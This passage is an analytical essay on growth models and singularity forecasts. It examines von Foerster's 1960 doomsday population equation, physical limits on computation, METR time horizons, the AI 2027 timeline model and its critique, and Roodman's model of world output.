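Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the philosophical case for runaway growth, in which self-improving AI agents soon surpass an ordinary person's intelligence by orders of magnitude. He argues that this case rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported well enough. His reasons for doubt include the growing difficulty of finding ideas, bottlenecks in parts of the process that do not improve, limited physical resources, and the tendency of large increases in computing power to bring much smaller increases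 in ability. He adds that such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence, and finds that the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom do not supply it.

If each generation of AI is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that gains are passed on in full, would have to hold for all of them. Evidence from the first two or three generations would leave the thesis unsupported for the rest.

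Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a lack of support for it is not evidence of a nearby ceiling. Suppose the first generation brings a gain of 10 per cent and each later gain is 5 per cent smaller than the one before, so that 10 is followed by 9.5. Intelligence levels off at about 7 times its starting value. If the gains shrink by 2 per cent each time, it levels off at about 130 times. Both cases have diminishing returns and a ceiling, but only the second gives an increase of two orders of magnitude. Nobody has measured these returns well enough to tell such cases apart. Thorstad's argument is therefore a good reason not to be confident in the hypothesis, but a weaker reason to believe that progress will stop early.

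### Slow adoption

Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 debate, wrote that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed out that very fast minds would still have to carry out experiments and wait for the results, and that they would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the building of products and from *diffusion*, the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that diffusion is slow because people have to learn new habits and organisations have to change how they work. They cite electricity as a precedent. Factories gained little when they replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners redesigned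 their buildings and workflows around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further in work where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

Later surveys show AI use rising from a low level. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate that the usage rate was about 30 per cent in late 2024 and 36 per cent in late 2025, while another researcher found that only about 13 per cent of working-age adults used the technology every day. The share of working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 5.7 per cent by mid-2025.

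These last two figures are consistent with very different forecasts. The share rose by 1.6 percentage points, or 39 per cent, in about eight months. It will reach half of all working hours in about 18 years if it keeps adding 1.6 points every eight months, but in four to five years if it keeps growing by 39 per cent over the same interval.

The main reply to the diffusion argument is that recursive self-improvement does not require the whole economy to adopt AI. An AI company can use its own system for research as soon as it is ready, whether or not any hospital has adopted it. AI could then become far more capable while most workplaces changed little. But the company still buys chips, electricity and buildings from that slower economy, so the reply is stronger for software improvements than for hardware improvements. Slow diffusion also limits only the speed of change, as with electricity,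 which did transform factories but took decades to do so.

### How far away the physical limits are

Anyone who thinks the ceiling is distant can point to the gap between present computers and the laws of physics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nordhaus reports that ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used about 55 joules per operation, while a desktop computer of 2017 used about 75 watts for 10¹³ operations per second, or 7.5 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation. Energy use per operation fell by a factor of nearly ten trillion in about 70 years but was still far above the minimum.

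If each operation on the desktop erases 1,000 bits, the desktop still uses about 2.6 million times Landauer's minimum energy. At the historical pace, computers would close this gap in about 35 years. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased less could do more with the same energy.

A more remote limit concerns speed. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), calculated how many operations one kilogram of matter could perform in a second if all of its energy went into computing. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another, and the energy of a mass m is mc². The maximum is therefore

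2mc²/(πħ) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. This is about 5 × 10³⁷ times what the desktop can do. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, and it would resemble a nuclear explosion more than a chip.

Yet steady exponential growth would reach even a limit this far above present ability within a few lifetimes. A one-kilogram machine that starts at 10¹³ operations per second and doubles in speed every two years would get there after 125 doublings, or about 250 years.

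Nordhaus doubts that physical limits on resources would hold back growth, because better design and miniaturisation can reduce the energy and materials needed per unit of output, perhaps as fast as output grows. His computing figures support this for the past 70 years, but Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is a reason not to extrapolate them indefinitely.

We can also infer little about intelligence directly from physical limits. A computer a million times as fast is not necessarily a million times as good at medicine or diplomacy. Alexander Chislenko, another participant in the 1998 debate, observed that people who could model an insect's mind and then got a million times more computing power would have only "a lot of very fast insects". The extra computing power would not by itself give them better designs.

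### Ceilings below the physical limits

Progress may stop well before it reaches the limits of physics. Ord lists six places where an intelligence explosion could level off:

- *Intelligence itself.* Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game that is stacked against it, and it could not see far ahead in chaotic systems such as the map x → 4x(1−x).
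- *Intelligence per unit of resource.* The best possible software and hardware would still need matter and energy. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and expansion beyond the solar system would be slow.
- *The type of hardware.* The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- *The type of algorithm.* The best possible neural network may make much worse use of a computer than some other method would.
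- *Training data.* Some knowledge is missing from the available data, especially skills that people cannot put into words and facts about particular situations.
- *Earlier limits.* The first AI in the chain may have flaws that stop the process before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

The lower ceilings on this list are nearer but less firm. A new type of chip or algorithm could remove the ceiling set by the old one, as transistors did for vacuum tubes, whereas no invention would change the speed of light. Ord adds that an explosion might end far below the limits of intelligence, and that different explosions could end at different levels. Whatever emerges would therefore not necessarily be omniscient or perfectly rational.

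In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that software efficiency could improve by roughly 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from the point when AI can do all the work of AI research. At a tenfold improvement each year, progress would last six years at the low figure and sixteen at the high one. The range is based on judgement rather than measurement, because nobody has built software near its limits. Davidson and Houlden are confident that software has a ceiling, but their low and high estimates of where it lies differ by a factor of ten billion.

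### How an intelligence explosion would level off

Growth that meets a ceiling usually slows down gradually. The simplest model starts with exponential growth and subtracts a term that is tiny at first:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

When A is 1 per cent of K, the second term cancels 1 per cent of the growth. When A is half of K, it cancels half, and when A reaches K, growth stops. The result is the *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that levels off at K. Ord points out that a similar term could stop growth that is faster than exponential. The term might represent a system running out of room for improvement or being hampered by its own size and complexity.

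Ord expects generation time to have a minimum, so AI could also reach a limit on how fast it improves before it reaches a limit on ability. Some ways of improving AI take seconds, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model, but their gains soon run out if nothing else changes. Training a better model takes months. Replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. Faster research might shorten each of these times considerably, but not to zero.

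He describes a plausible course in four phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation time falls. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
3. Generation time reaches its minimum. If each generation still improves ability by the same percentage, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Ability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

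To illustrate how different the phases could be, suppose that each generation is 50 per cent more able than the last, that the first takes a year, and that each later one takes 20 per cent less time until the time reaches the minimum of one month. The second phase then lasts 12 generations, or about four years and eight months, and multiplies ability by 130. In the third phase, ability grows 130-fold every year. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, AI comes close to it after roughly two years of the third phase.

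A curve with a finite-time singularity might fit the data from the second phase well, but it would fail when generation time stopped falling and again near the ceiling. The course of growth also depends on the assumption that every generation brings the same percentage gain. If each generation added only a fixed amount, growth in the third phase would be linear.

### A ceiling that nobody can locate

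Critics of the singularity often point out that seemingly exponential growth tends to turn into an S-curve. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, a Stanford University student project, cites the physicist Theodore Modis, who gives world population and oil production as examples. It also quotes Gordon Moore, who said that his observation about chips could not hold forever because of "the nature of exponentials". This is a good argument that growth will end, but it does not establish when.

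Take two logistic curves that both start at 1 and initially grow at a rate of 0.5 a year. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. The value at time t is

A(t) = K / [1 + (K − 1)e^(−0.5t)]

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 36 | 54 |
| 12 | 80 | 388 |
| 20 | 99.5 | 6,880 |

At year 4 the curves differ by about 6 per cent, which an ordinary measurement error could hide. By year 20 one is nearly 70 times as high as the other. A forecaster at year 4 may be certain that growth will level off without knowing whether it will level off at 100 or at 10,000.

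Collecting more data in the early years helps only a little. The growth rate falls short of 0.5 by the fraction A/K, so the ceiling barely affects the data until the quantity reaches a noticeable fraction of it. A third curve with a ceiling of a million would differ from the second by less than a tenth of 1 per cent at year 4.

The data can still rule out ceilings that are very close. Suppose the forecaster knows the initial growth rate exactly and measures 7.39 at year 4, the value for pure exponential growth, with an error of at most 1 per cent. The ceiling must then be above about 640, because a lower one would have pulled the curve down by more than 1 per cent. In practice the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a slightly faster rate with a low ceiling can fit them about as well as a slower rate with a high one.

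The problem is worse for AI, because nobody knows whether ability follows a logistic curve, and measurements over a limited range cannot show the shape of the rest of the curve. Knowledge of a distant ceiling therefore has to come mainly from theory, as Landauer's and Lloyd's limits do. Progress cannot pass such limits, but it may stop far below them.

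## What it shows when a model predicts infinity

Some growth equations go to infinity on a specific date. If the quantity cannot be infinite, the equation must fail on or before that date. Many writers have read more into these dates, for example by taking them as warnings that growth is about to stop or that history is about to change course. The date in the best-known forecast of this kind has passed, so we can now check it.

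### An infinite population by November 2026

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated when the world's population would become infinite if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

In most species, they observed, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. They suggested that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then be better at surviving, so its growth rate would rise with its size N:

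growth rate of N = a₀N^(1/k)

This is the general growth equation with an exponent of 1 + 1/k, and its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)ᵏ

where t₀ is the date on which N becomes infinite. They found 24 independent estimates of world population since the time of Christ and chose the constants that fitted them best:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The estimates typically differed from the resulting curve by about 7 per cent. Because k is almost exactly 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining years halve. The growth exponent is 2.01, close to the 2 that Kremer later derived from his theory of ideas.

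Von Foerster and colleagues expressed confidence in their predicted date. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and put their own accuracy at about 10 years. As a share of the time remaining, these errors are roughly 24, 26, 14 and 15 per cent, so most of the improvement came from being closer to the date. They also remarked that they extrapolated only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. That is true of the years, but they extrapolated the population from less than 3 billion to infinity.

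The table compares their equation with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population from the equation | Actual population | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 3.97 billion | 4.4 billion | 11 per cent too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 billion | 6.2 billion | 12 per cent too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | More than three times too high |

The first two results are good for a forecast made in 1960. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the equation was closer to the actual population than many demographers' projections were, and that population began to fall below what it predicted around 1993.

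### Why the equation failed

The equation began to fail long before 1993. It requires a growth rate of 0.99/(t₀ − t), which was 1.5 per cent in 1963. Actual growth peaked that year at about 2.3 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), and then declined to about 1 per cent in 2020. The required rate kept rising, to 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 14 per cent in 2020. Because population had run ahead of the curve in the 1960s, the slowdown was hard to see in the totals for years, and comparing growth rates would have revealed the problem much earlier.

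Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. Newsbomb's *Ο κόσμος θα τελειώσει σε δύο εβδομάδες, Παρασκευή και 13* (2026) gives the explanation that many population experts favour. Better medicine, sanitation and food production kept more children alive, so population soared, but once parents could expect their children to survive, they had fewer. Contraception and city life reinforced the change. The equation could not represent any of these changes because its growth rate depends only on the number of people.

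Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that people would have to roughly halve the birth rate to stop the growth, and imagined a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population steady. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, although nobody built a worldwide control mechanism.

Even if families had stayed large, the equation would have failed before its predicted date. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population. If every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25 per cent a year, and the equation requires faster growth than that from late 2022. A critic in 1960 could therefore have worked out that the curve had to break by late 2022, but not that it would break three decades earlier or that smaller families would be the cause.

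### Whether the authors meant it

The choice of a single day, Friday 13 November 2026, has led people to ask whether the whole article was a joke. The fitted date, 2026.87, does fall in mid-November, but 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, and the margin of 5.50 years on either side includes about 4,000 other days. In another joke, the article runs the equation backwards to find when the population was one, a hypothetical "Adam", and gets a date about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

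The historian Alan MacEachern, who studied von Foerster's papers, points out that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character. Von Foerster defended the article in spirited letters to *Science*, which had published it, and then never wrote about human population again. He was once fooled himself, when the journal sent him a letter it planned to print and he wrote a withering rebuttal, only to learn at the last moment that the letter was a joke. MacEachern thinks von Foerster may have been betting that people would avoid disaster if women were free to decide how many children to have.

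The test does not depend on the answer. The article's subtitle made the forecast conditional on growth continuing as before, and the authors fitted the equation to real data.

When the day came, researchers at a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna discussed threats such as superintelligent computers and antibiotic resistance, and asked whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) gives the examples of acid rain and the ozone layer, where dire forecasts led governments to act. But birth rates fell for many reasons, and it would be hard to show that the doomsday article was one of them. Briefly News' *Friday 13th Doomsday Prediction* (2026) quotes people who joked that a Microsoft Outlook outage was the end of the world.

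### What the margin of error left out

The 5.50-year margin understates how wrong the forecast could be. Moving the date to the late end of the margin, with the other constants unchanged, still gives 14.8 billion people in 2020, nearly twice the true number. Matching the true number would require a date in 2043, three times the margin from the original date, and the equation would still predict an infinite population then.

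The margin is misleading because von Foerster and colleagues calculated it by assuming the equation was correct. It covers errors in the constants caused by scatter in the data, but not the possibility that the true curve has another shape, which no statistic computed from within a single equation can cover.

A later study, which used population data up to 2023, shows how much this matters. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plotted 1/N instead of N. If N follows von Foerster's curve, 1/N falls in an almost straight line and reaches zero on the date when N becomes infinite. From about 1800 to 2000, the data do lie close to such a line, which would reach zero in 2030. After 2000 they bend away from it. Yakovenko therefore replaced the line with a curve that approaches zero and turns back, which near 2030 gives

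N = C / √[(2030 − t)² + 32²]

with C = 2.63 × 10¹¹. Long before 2030, the 32 hardly matters and the curve looks like von Foerster's. Close to 2030, it keeps the denominator above zero, so N peaks at 8.23 billion.

With these constants, adding the 32 lowers the population for 1958 by less than 9 per cent. Von Foerster's data were scattered by about 7 per cent, so he could hardly have told the two curves apart. Yet adding the 32 changes the population for 2030 from infinity to 8.23 billion.

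Yakovenko also found that the rapid curve began only around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Population before then fits a slower curve that would become infinite in the year 3130. This undermines the claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted the date to within 110 years. On Yakovenko's figures, a forecaster with data up to 1700 would have been wrong by about 1,100 years, because population was about to shift to the rapid curve.

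The new curve may also have the wrong shape. It is symmetrical, so it predicts that the population will fall after 2030 as fast as it rose before, to about 5.8 billion in 2062. The United Nations expects growth to continue until 2084 and reach 10.3 billion. The UN's estimate for 2024, about 8.2 billion, was already close to Yakovenko's maximum, although he fitted the World Bank's slightly lower figures. The next few years should show which forecast is better.

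### Three ways to read the date

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, describe two common interpretations of a date on which a model predicts infinity, and argue for a third.

Some writers take a prediction of infinity as a sign that growth must slow. This is sound for anything that needs space, food or energy, but it shows only that the quantity must fall below the model's curve sometime before the predicted date. The quantity can keep growing after that. World population, for example, has risen by more than 2 billion since it began to fall behind von Foerster's equation.

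Others take the date as a sign of a coming transformation. This view is popular in Big History, a field that treats everything from the Big Bang to the present as one story. Its followers list turning points, such as the first stars, the origin of life, farming and the internet, and find that the gaps between them keep shrinking. Bellina and colleagues fitted two such lists and got infinite rates of change in 2029 and 2027. But people chose the events on these lists, and anyone who knows recent history in more detail than ancient history will include more events from recent times. The gaps will then appear to shrink toward the present, no matter when someone makes the list.

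An apparent success can also be a coincidence. An earlier curve fitted to world output per person reached infinity in 2005, and a financial crisis followed in 2008. Bellina and colleagues call the match essentially coincidental.

The best case for expecting a change of regime comes from finance, because there is a mechanism for it. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, define a bubble as a period when a price grows faster than exponentially. The rising price attracts buyers, who push it up further. The market grows steadily more fragile until almost any disturbance can bring it down. They argue that one can therefore recognise a bubble before it bursts. However, a crash is likely because the buyers depend on further rises, so a similar curve for population or computing power would not imply a similar crash. To show that the predicted dates are useful, a forecaster would have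 to publish them in advance and count the false alarms.

Bellina and colleagues consider the infinity an artefact of treating time as continuous. Real populations change in steps, and a model with steps of fixed length stays finite at every date, as Ord's feedback loops do. They conclude that the date at which the model predicts infinity has practically nothing to do with real constraints on growth, because these simple models include none.

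They are right that calculating growth in steps keeps the population from becoming infinite, but it does not make the forecast sensible. Suppose the population was 3 billion in 1960 and every 25 years it grows by 25 times the annual increase in von Foerster's equation, with k rounded to 1. It reaches 4.3 billion in 1985 and 6.8 billion in 2010, both fairly close to the truth. It then reaches 13 billion in 2035, 38 billion in 2060 and about 8 trillion in 2110. The model is useless after about 2010 because it still assumes that more people always means faster growth.

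### Infinities in physics

The astrophysicist Piet Hut argues in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017) that the infinities produced by physicists' equations have always been signs of new physics and never descriptions of the world.

His main example is the atom. Early in the twentieth century, physicists pictured electrons circling a nucleus as planets circle the Sun. But a circling electric charge radiates energy, so according to the theory of the time the electron should spiral inward. In a hydrogen atom, it would take about a hundred-billionth of a second to reach the nucleus, where the attraction between two point-like particles becomes infinite. Nobody concluded that atoms were about to collapse, because atoms last. Quantum theory later explained that they last because a hydrogen atom has a lowest possible energy, and an electron in that state has no lower one to fall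 to.

The infinity correctly showed that the old theory was incomplete, but it did not indicate what would replace it. The old theory was also wrong from the start of the predicted collapse, because the electron never begins to spiral inward. So a model that predicts an infinity may be unreliable even far from it.

Black holes provide a different lesson. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of the space around a concentrated mass. One of its terms is

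1 / (1 − rₛ/r)

where r measures distance from the centre and rₛ marks the event horizon. The term becomes infinite at r = rₛ. In Schwarzschild's coordinates, an object falling in also takes forever to reach the horizon. Yet a clock carried by the object would record only a finite time, and in other coordinates no term becomes infinite there. As Ord recounts, physicists needed decades to establish that the infinity came from the coordinates.

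They call this a *coordinate singularity*. The Mercator projection, which many wall maps use, has one at the North Pole. The pole is infinitely far from the equator on the map, but an explorer can walk across the real pole.

To tell whether an infinity comes from the coordinates, physicists calculate something that is the same in all of them. For Schwarzschild's black hole, one measure of the curvature of space and time is

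12rₛ² / r⁶

At the horizon this equals 12/rₛ⁴, which is finite. At the centre, where r = 0, it is infinite in every coordinate system. Ord calls this infinity an *essential singularity*, a term that has a different meaning in the mathematics von Neumann and Ulam would have known. Most physicists expect a better theory of gravity to remove the infinity.

The horizon is therefore an exception to Hut's rule, because removing its infinity required better coordinates, not new physics. His application of the rule to technology is also weak. He criticises people who extrapolate exponential trends, such as growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but an exponential curve never becomes infinite. His objection to extending a trend too far is reasonable, but it has nothing to do with singularities.

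### Measures of AI that could become infinite

Ord applies the same distinction to AI. Engineers often measure a machine's reliability by its *mean time between failures*, the average time it works before something goes wrong. An AI system that fails at 10 per cent of one-hour tasks fails about once every 10 hours. If it fails at 1 per cent, it fails about once every 100 hours, and if it never fails, its mean time between failures is infinite.

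A perfectly ordinary improvement can therefore look like an explosion. Suppose that the system succeeds at 90 per cent of its tasks and gains one percentage point a month. After t months, its mean time between failures in hours is

100 / (10 − t)

This is von Foerster's equation with different constants and k = 1. The measure is 20 hours after five months, 100 after nine months and 1,000 three days before the end of the tenth month. At the end of that month it becomes infinite, although the success rate has only reached 100 per cent and the system's progress never sped up.

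But some measure always stays finite, so finding one doesn't show that an infinity is harmless. That depends on whether the value the measure reaches describes something possible. Zero failures is possible, at least on a limited set of tasks. For a population of N, the finite measure is 1/N, which reaches zero only if there are infinitely many people, so von Foerster's forecast still fails when restated this way.

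METR's *task time horizon*, the most widely used measure of general AI ability, behaves somewhat like the mean time between failures. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of how each AI system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds 50 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent in a stricter version.

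In a simple model, an AI system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. If that chance is about 5 per cent, its 50 per cent horizon is about 14 hours. At 1 per cent it is 69 hours, and at 0.1 per cent it is 690. If the system stops making fatal mistakes, its success rate never falls to 50 per cent however long the task, so the horizon is infinite.

Such a system would be extremely useful, but Ord points out that it might not be as intelligent as a person. It could lack skills that the tasks do not test, such as creativity or learning quickly from a few examples. Another system could still be far better, even at the same kinds of work, by solving harder problems with much less computing power. He adds that an infinite horizon would not suggest that AI was improving itself ever faster, because the horizon measures task length, not the system's speed.

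METR could not observe an infinite horizon even if a model had one, because its longest tasks take people about 16 hours. It warns against using its current tasks to estimate horizons longer than that.

### The accelerating curve in *AI 2027*

One prominent forecast used a time horizon that becomes infinite. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. A separate forecast supports its dates by estimating when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of that forecast's two methods extrapolates METR's 80 per cent time horizon until it is long enough for such a system.

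They gave roughly equal weight, about 40 per cent each, to two curves. Both start at 15 minutes in 2025, with a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. On one curve every doubling takes that long. On the other, each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The doubling times on the accelerating curve add up to

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years. After t months, the horizon is

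H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

| Months after the start | Steady doubling | Accelerating doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours, or about five working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, points out that the date when this curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 per cent reduction, not on AI's starting capability. After that date the formula produces nonsense. For 2030, it gives a time horizon of −2542 − 11372i, a complex number.

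The forecasters used the curve only until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder, then switched to another method. titotal accepts that a curve can be a fair approximation for a short time even if it later breaks down. But the approaching infinity affects the forecast well before the curve reaches it. The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, differed 80-fold on the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years and Jurkovic a month and a half. With 2,000 working hours to a year, the accelerating curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 29 months and Lifland's after 37, so the disagreement shifts the date by only eight months, compared with more than two years under steady doubling. Starting the accelerating curve at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would also delay Lifland's date by only about eight months.

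The 10 per cent reduction matters far more. If each doubling took 5 per cent less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and if each took 15 per cent less, after 30. The forecasters did more than von Foerster to allow for an error in the model's form, because they used two curves. But for the accelerating curve in the original model, they included uncertainty in the first doubling time and treated the 10 per cent, which mattered most, as exactly known.

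They gave three reasons to expect acceleration, and titotal disputed all of them.

- *Shorter delays before release.* Companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after training them. But if older models had waited longer, true progress was slower than the release dates suggest, so the argument points the other way. Lifland agreed to remove it.
- *Easier steps between long tasks.* For people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. That may not hold for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.
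- *Faster recent progress.* METR found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–25, compared with 7 months for 2019–25. But the faster pace could be temporary, or a one-time change to a new steady rate.

Ord's analysis offers a better defence of forecasting an infinite time horizon. If AI systems ever become so reliable that their success rate no longer falls as tasks get longer, their time horizon will have become infinite by a definite date. Steady doubling never produces an infinite horizon, so anyone who expects such systems must also expect growth to become faster than steady doubling at some point. The analysis does not support the assumption that each doubling takes exactly 10 per cent less time than the last, or the prediction of infinity after 45 months, and an infinite horizon would still not mean unlimited ability.

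In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters conceded "important limitations and a few outright errors", but argued that combining a model with intuition produces better forecasts than intuition alone. In the version on the forum LessWrong, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they thanked titotal for finding mistakes, rejected most of the criticisms and denied that the model was bad. They also reported that addressing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the time-horizon method's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's estimates for the constants.

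## How to state a forecast that is uncertain but bounded

A forecaster can be sure that a quantity will stay finite without having a reliable model of how it will grow. Reporting the model's infinity would be wrong, but reporting nothing would waste what the forecaster does know. A useful forecast deals separately with three kinds of uncertainty:

- *Parameters*: which values to give the numbers in the equation, such as the growth exponent.
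- *Form*: whether the equation itself is right, for example whether growth is continuous or comes in steps.
- *Ceiling*: the level at which growth stops.

Von Foerster's margin of 5.50 years covered only the parameters.

### Four exponents and a ceiling

Take the growth equation dA/dt = Aʳ, with A starting at 1, and suppose that a forecaster considers four exponents equally likely.

| Growth exponent r | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
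|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 12.9 | 97.7 |
| 1.4 | 3.6 | 55.9 | None (infinite at year 2.5) |

At year 3 the forecaster cannot calculate a mean, because one of the four cases has no value. If A instead follows the equation up to a ceiling of 10,000 and stays there, the mean at year 3 is 2,532. If the ceiling is a million, it is 250,032. The other three cases together add only 32 to either figure, so the mean depends almost entirely on the ceiling.

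The median is 58.9 with either ceiling. If growth slowed gradually as A approached 10,000 instead of stopping abruptly, the median would still be about 58.3.

The mean depends heavily on the ceiling even when the fastest case is unlikely. With a ceiling of a million and only a 1 per cent chance that r is 1.4, the mean is still about 10,000. Since early data give so little information about where a ceiling lies, anyone who reports an average should state the ceiling used to calculate it.

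The median has a weakness too, because it becomes sensitive to the ceiling once half of the cases have reached it. With r = 1.2, A reaches 10,000 a little after year 4. By year 5 the median is about 5,000 with the lower ceiling and 500,000 with the higher one.

Much of this spread comes from not knowing r. A forecaster who was certain that r was 1.1, the average of the four exponents, would predict 35 at year 3. Uncertainty about r widens that forecast to a range from 10.5 up to the ceiling. It also raises the mean from 35 to at least 2,532, because raising r increases A far more than lowering r by the same amount reduces it. Neither the wide range nor the high mean is evidence that growth will run away, because both can result from uncertainty about r without any new information about growth.

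An error in the form can matter more than either of the other two errors. Suppose A grows in yearly steps, increasing by Aʳ each year. The four values at year 3 are then 6.6, 8.0, 10.0 and 13.2. The median falls from 59 to 9, and no case comes near the ceiling. A forecaster who gives the two forms equal weight has eight cases, with a median of about 12 and a one in eight chance that A has reached its ceiling.

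### Twelve thousand years of economic growth

David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) is the most careful attempt to put probabilities on a growth curve of this kind. Roodman, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, modelled the value of everything the world produces in a year (gross world product) from 10,000 BC to 2019.

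He multiplied estimated population by estimated income per person. For 10,000 BC he assumed 4 million people living at subsistence on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, which gives $1.6 billion. By 2019 the total was $73.6 trillion. Because the ancient figures are so uncertain, he gave the oldest ones a third of the weight of modern ones.

His model is the growth equation with two additions. Informally, if Y is world product, then

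growth rate of Y = sYᴮ + δ + random shock

Here s measures how much output people reinvest, and δ allows for depreciation. B measures how much faster a larger economy grows, so the growth exponent is 1 + B. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each simulated history has its own shocks, which stand for events such as an epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years.

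In a less technical account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he explains that he hoped randomness would make an infinite economy possible but not inevitable. In the model, it remained almost inevitable. Starting from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The modelled probability that output stays finite, which is the only possible outcome in reality, is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

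According to a footnote, such extreme confidence is possible because the simulations include random shocks and uncertainty about the parameters, but not uncertainty about the model's structure. Other results in the technical paper suggest how much the structure and the choice of data matter. Different samples of world product give median dates of 2041 and 2060, and population alone gives 2175. When Roodman fitted the model to income per person, the median simulated history became infinite before 6600 BC. When he left out all data after 2000, the median date was 2031, 16 years earlier than when he included the next 19 years of data.

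He also tested the model by fitting it only to data from before a given date and comparing its forecast with what came next. If the model were right, the actual figures would fall evenly across the predicted range. Instead, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, the next two figures were above the 90th, and the four since 1990 were all low. These runs suggest that the process changed, first with the Industrial Revolution and again in recent decades.

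Roodman does not believe in the infinity. He says the model leaves out the time innovations take to spread, the way people change how they invest as circumstances change, and the limit that the flow of energy from the Sun and the Earth's interior puts on output. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, output in one simulation shot upward and then collapsed to almost nothing. He therefore takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might surge or crash.

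This reading is more defensible than a prediction of runaway growth, but it also depends on the model. He points out that standard economic models produce steady growth only when economists assume it, for instance by having technology improve at a fixed rate. If every input to production depends on output, the economy either explodes or decays. Yet American output per person has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7 per cent a year. He admits he cannot rule out that this steadiness is a century-scale pause in the acceleration, or the start of a slowdown.

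A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* objects that the result is unsurprising because it follows from assuming, much as Kremer did, that a larger population innovates more and so grows faster. But fitting the model to the data could have produced a B close to zero, and a statistical test on the longest series rejected steady exponential growth. Still, the data end at $74 trillion, so they cannot show that the same relation holds for an economy a thousand times larger.

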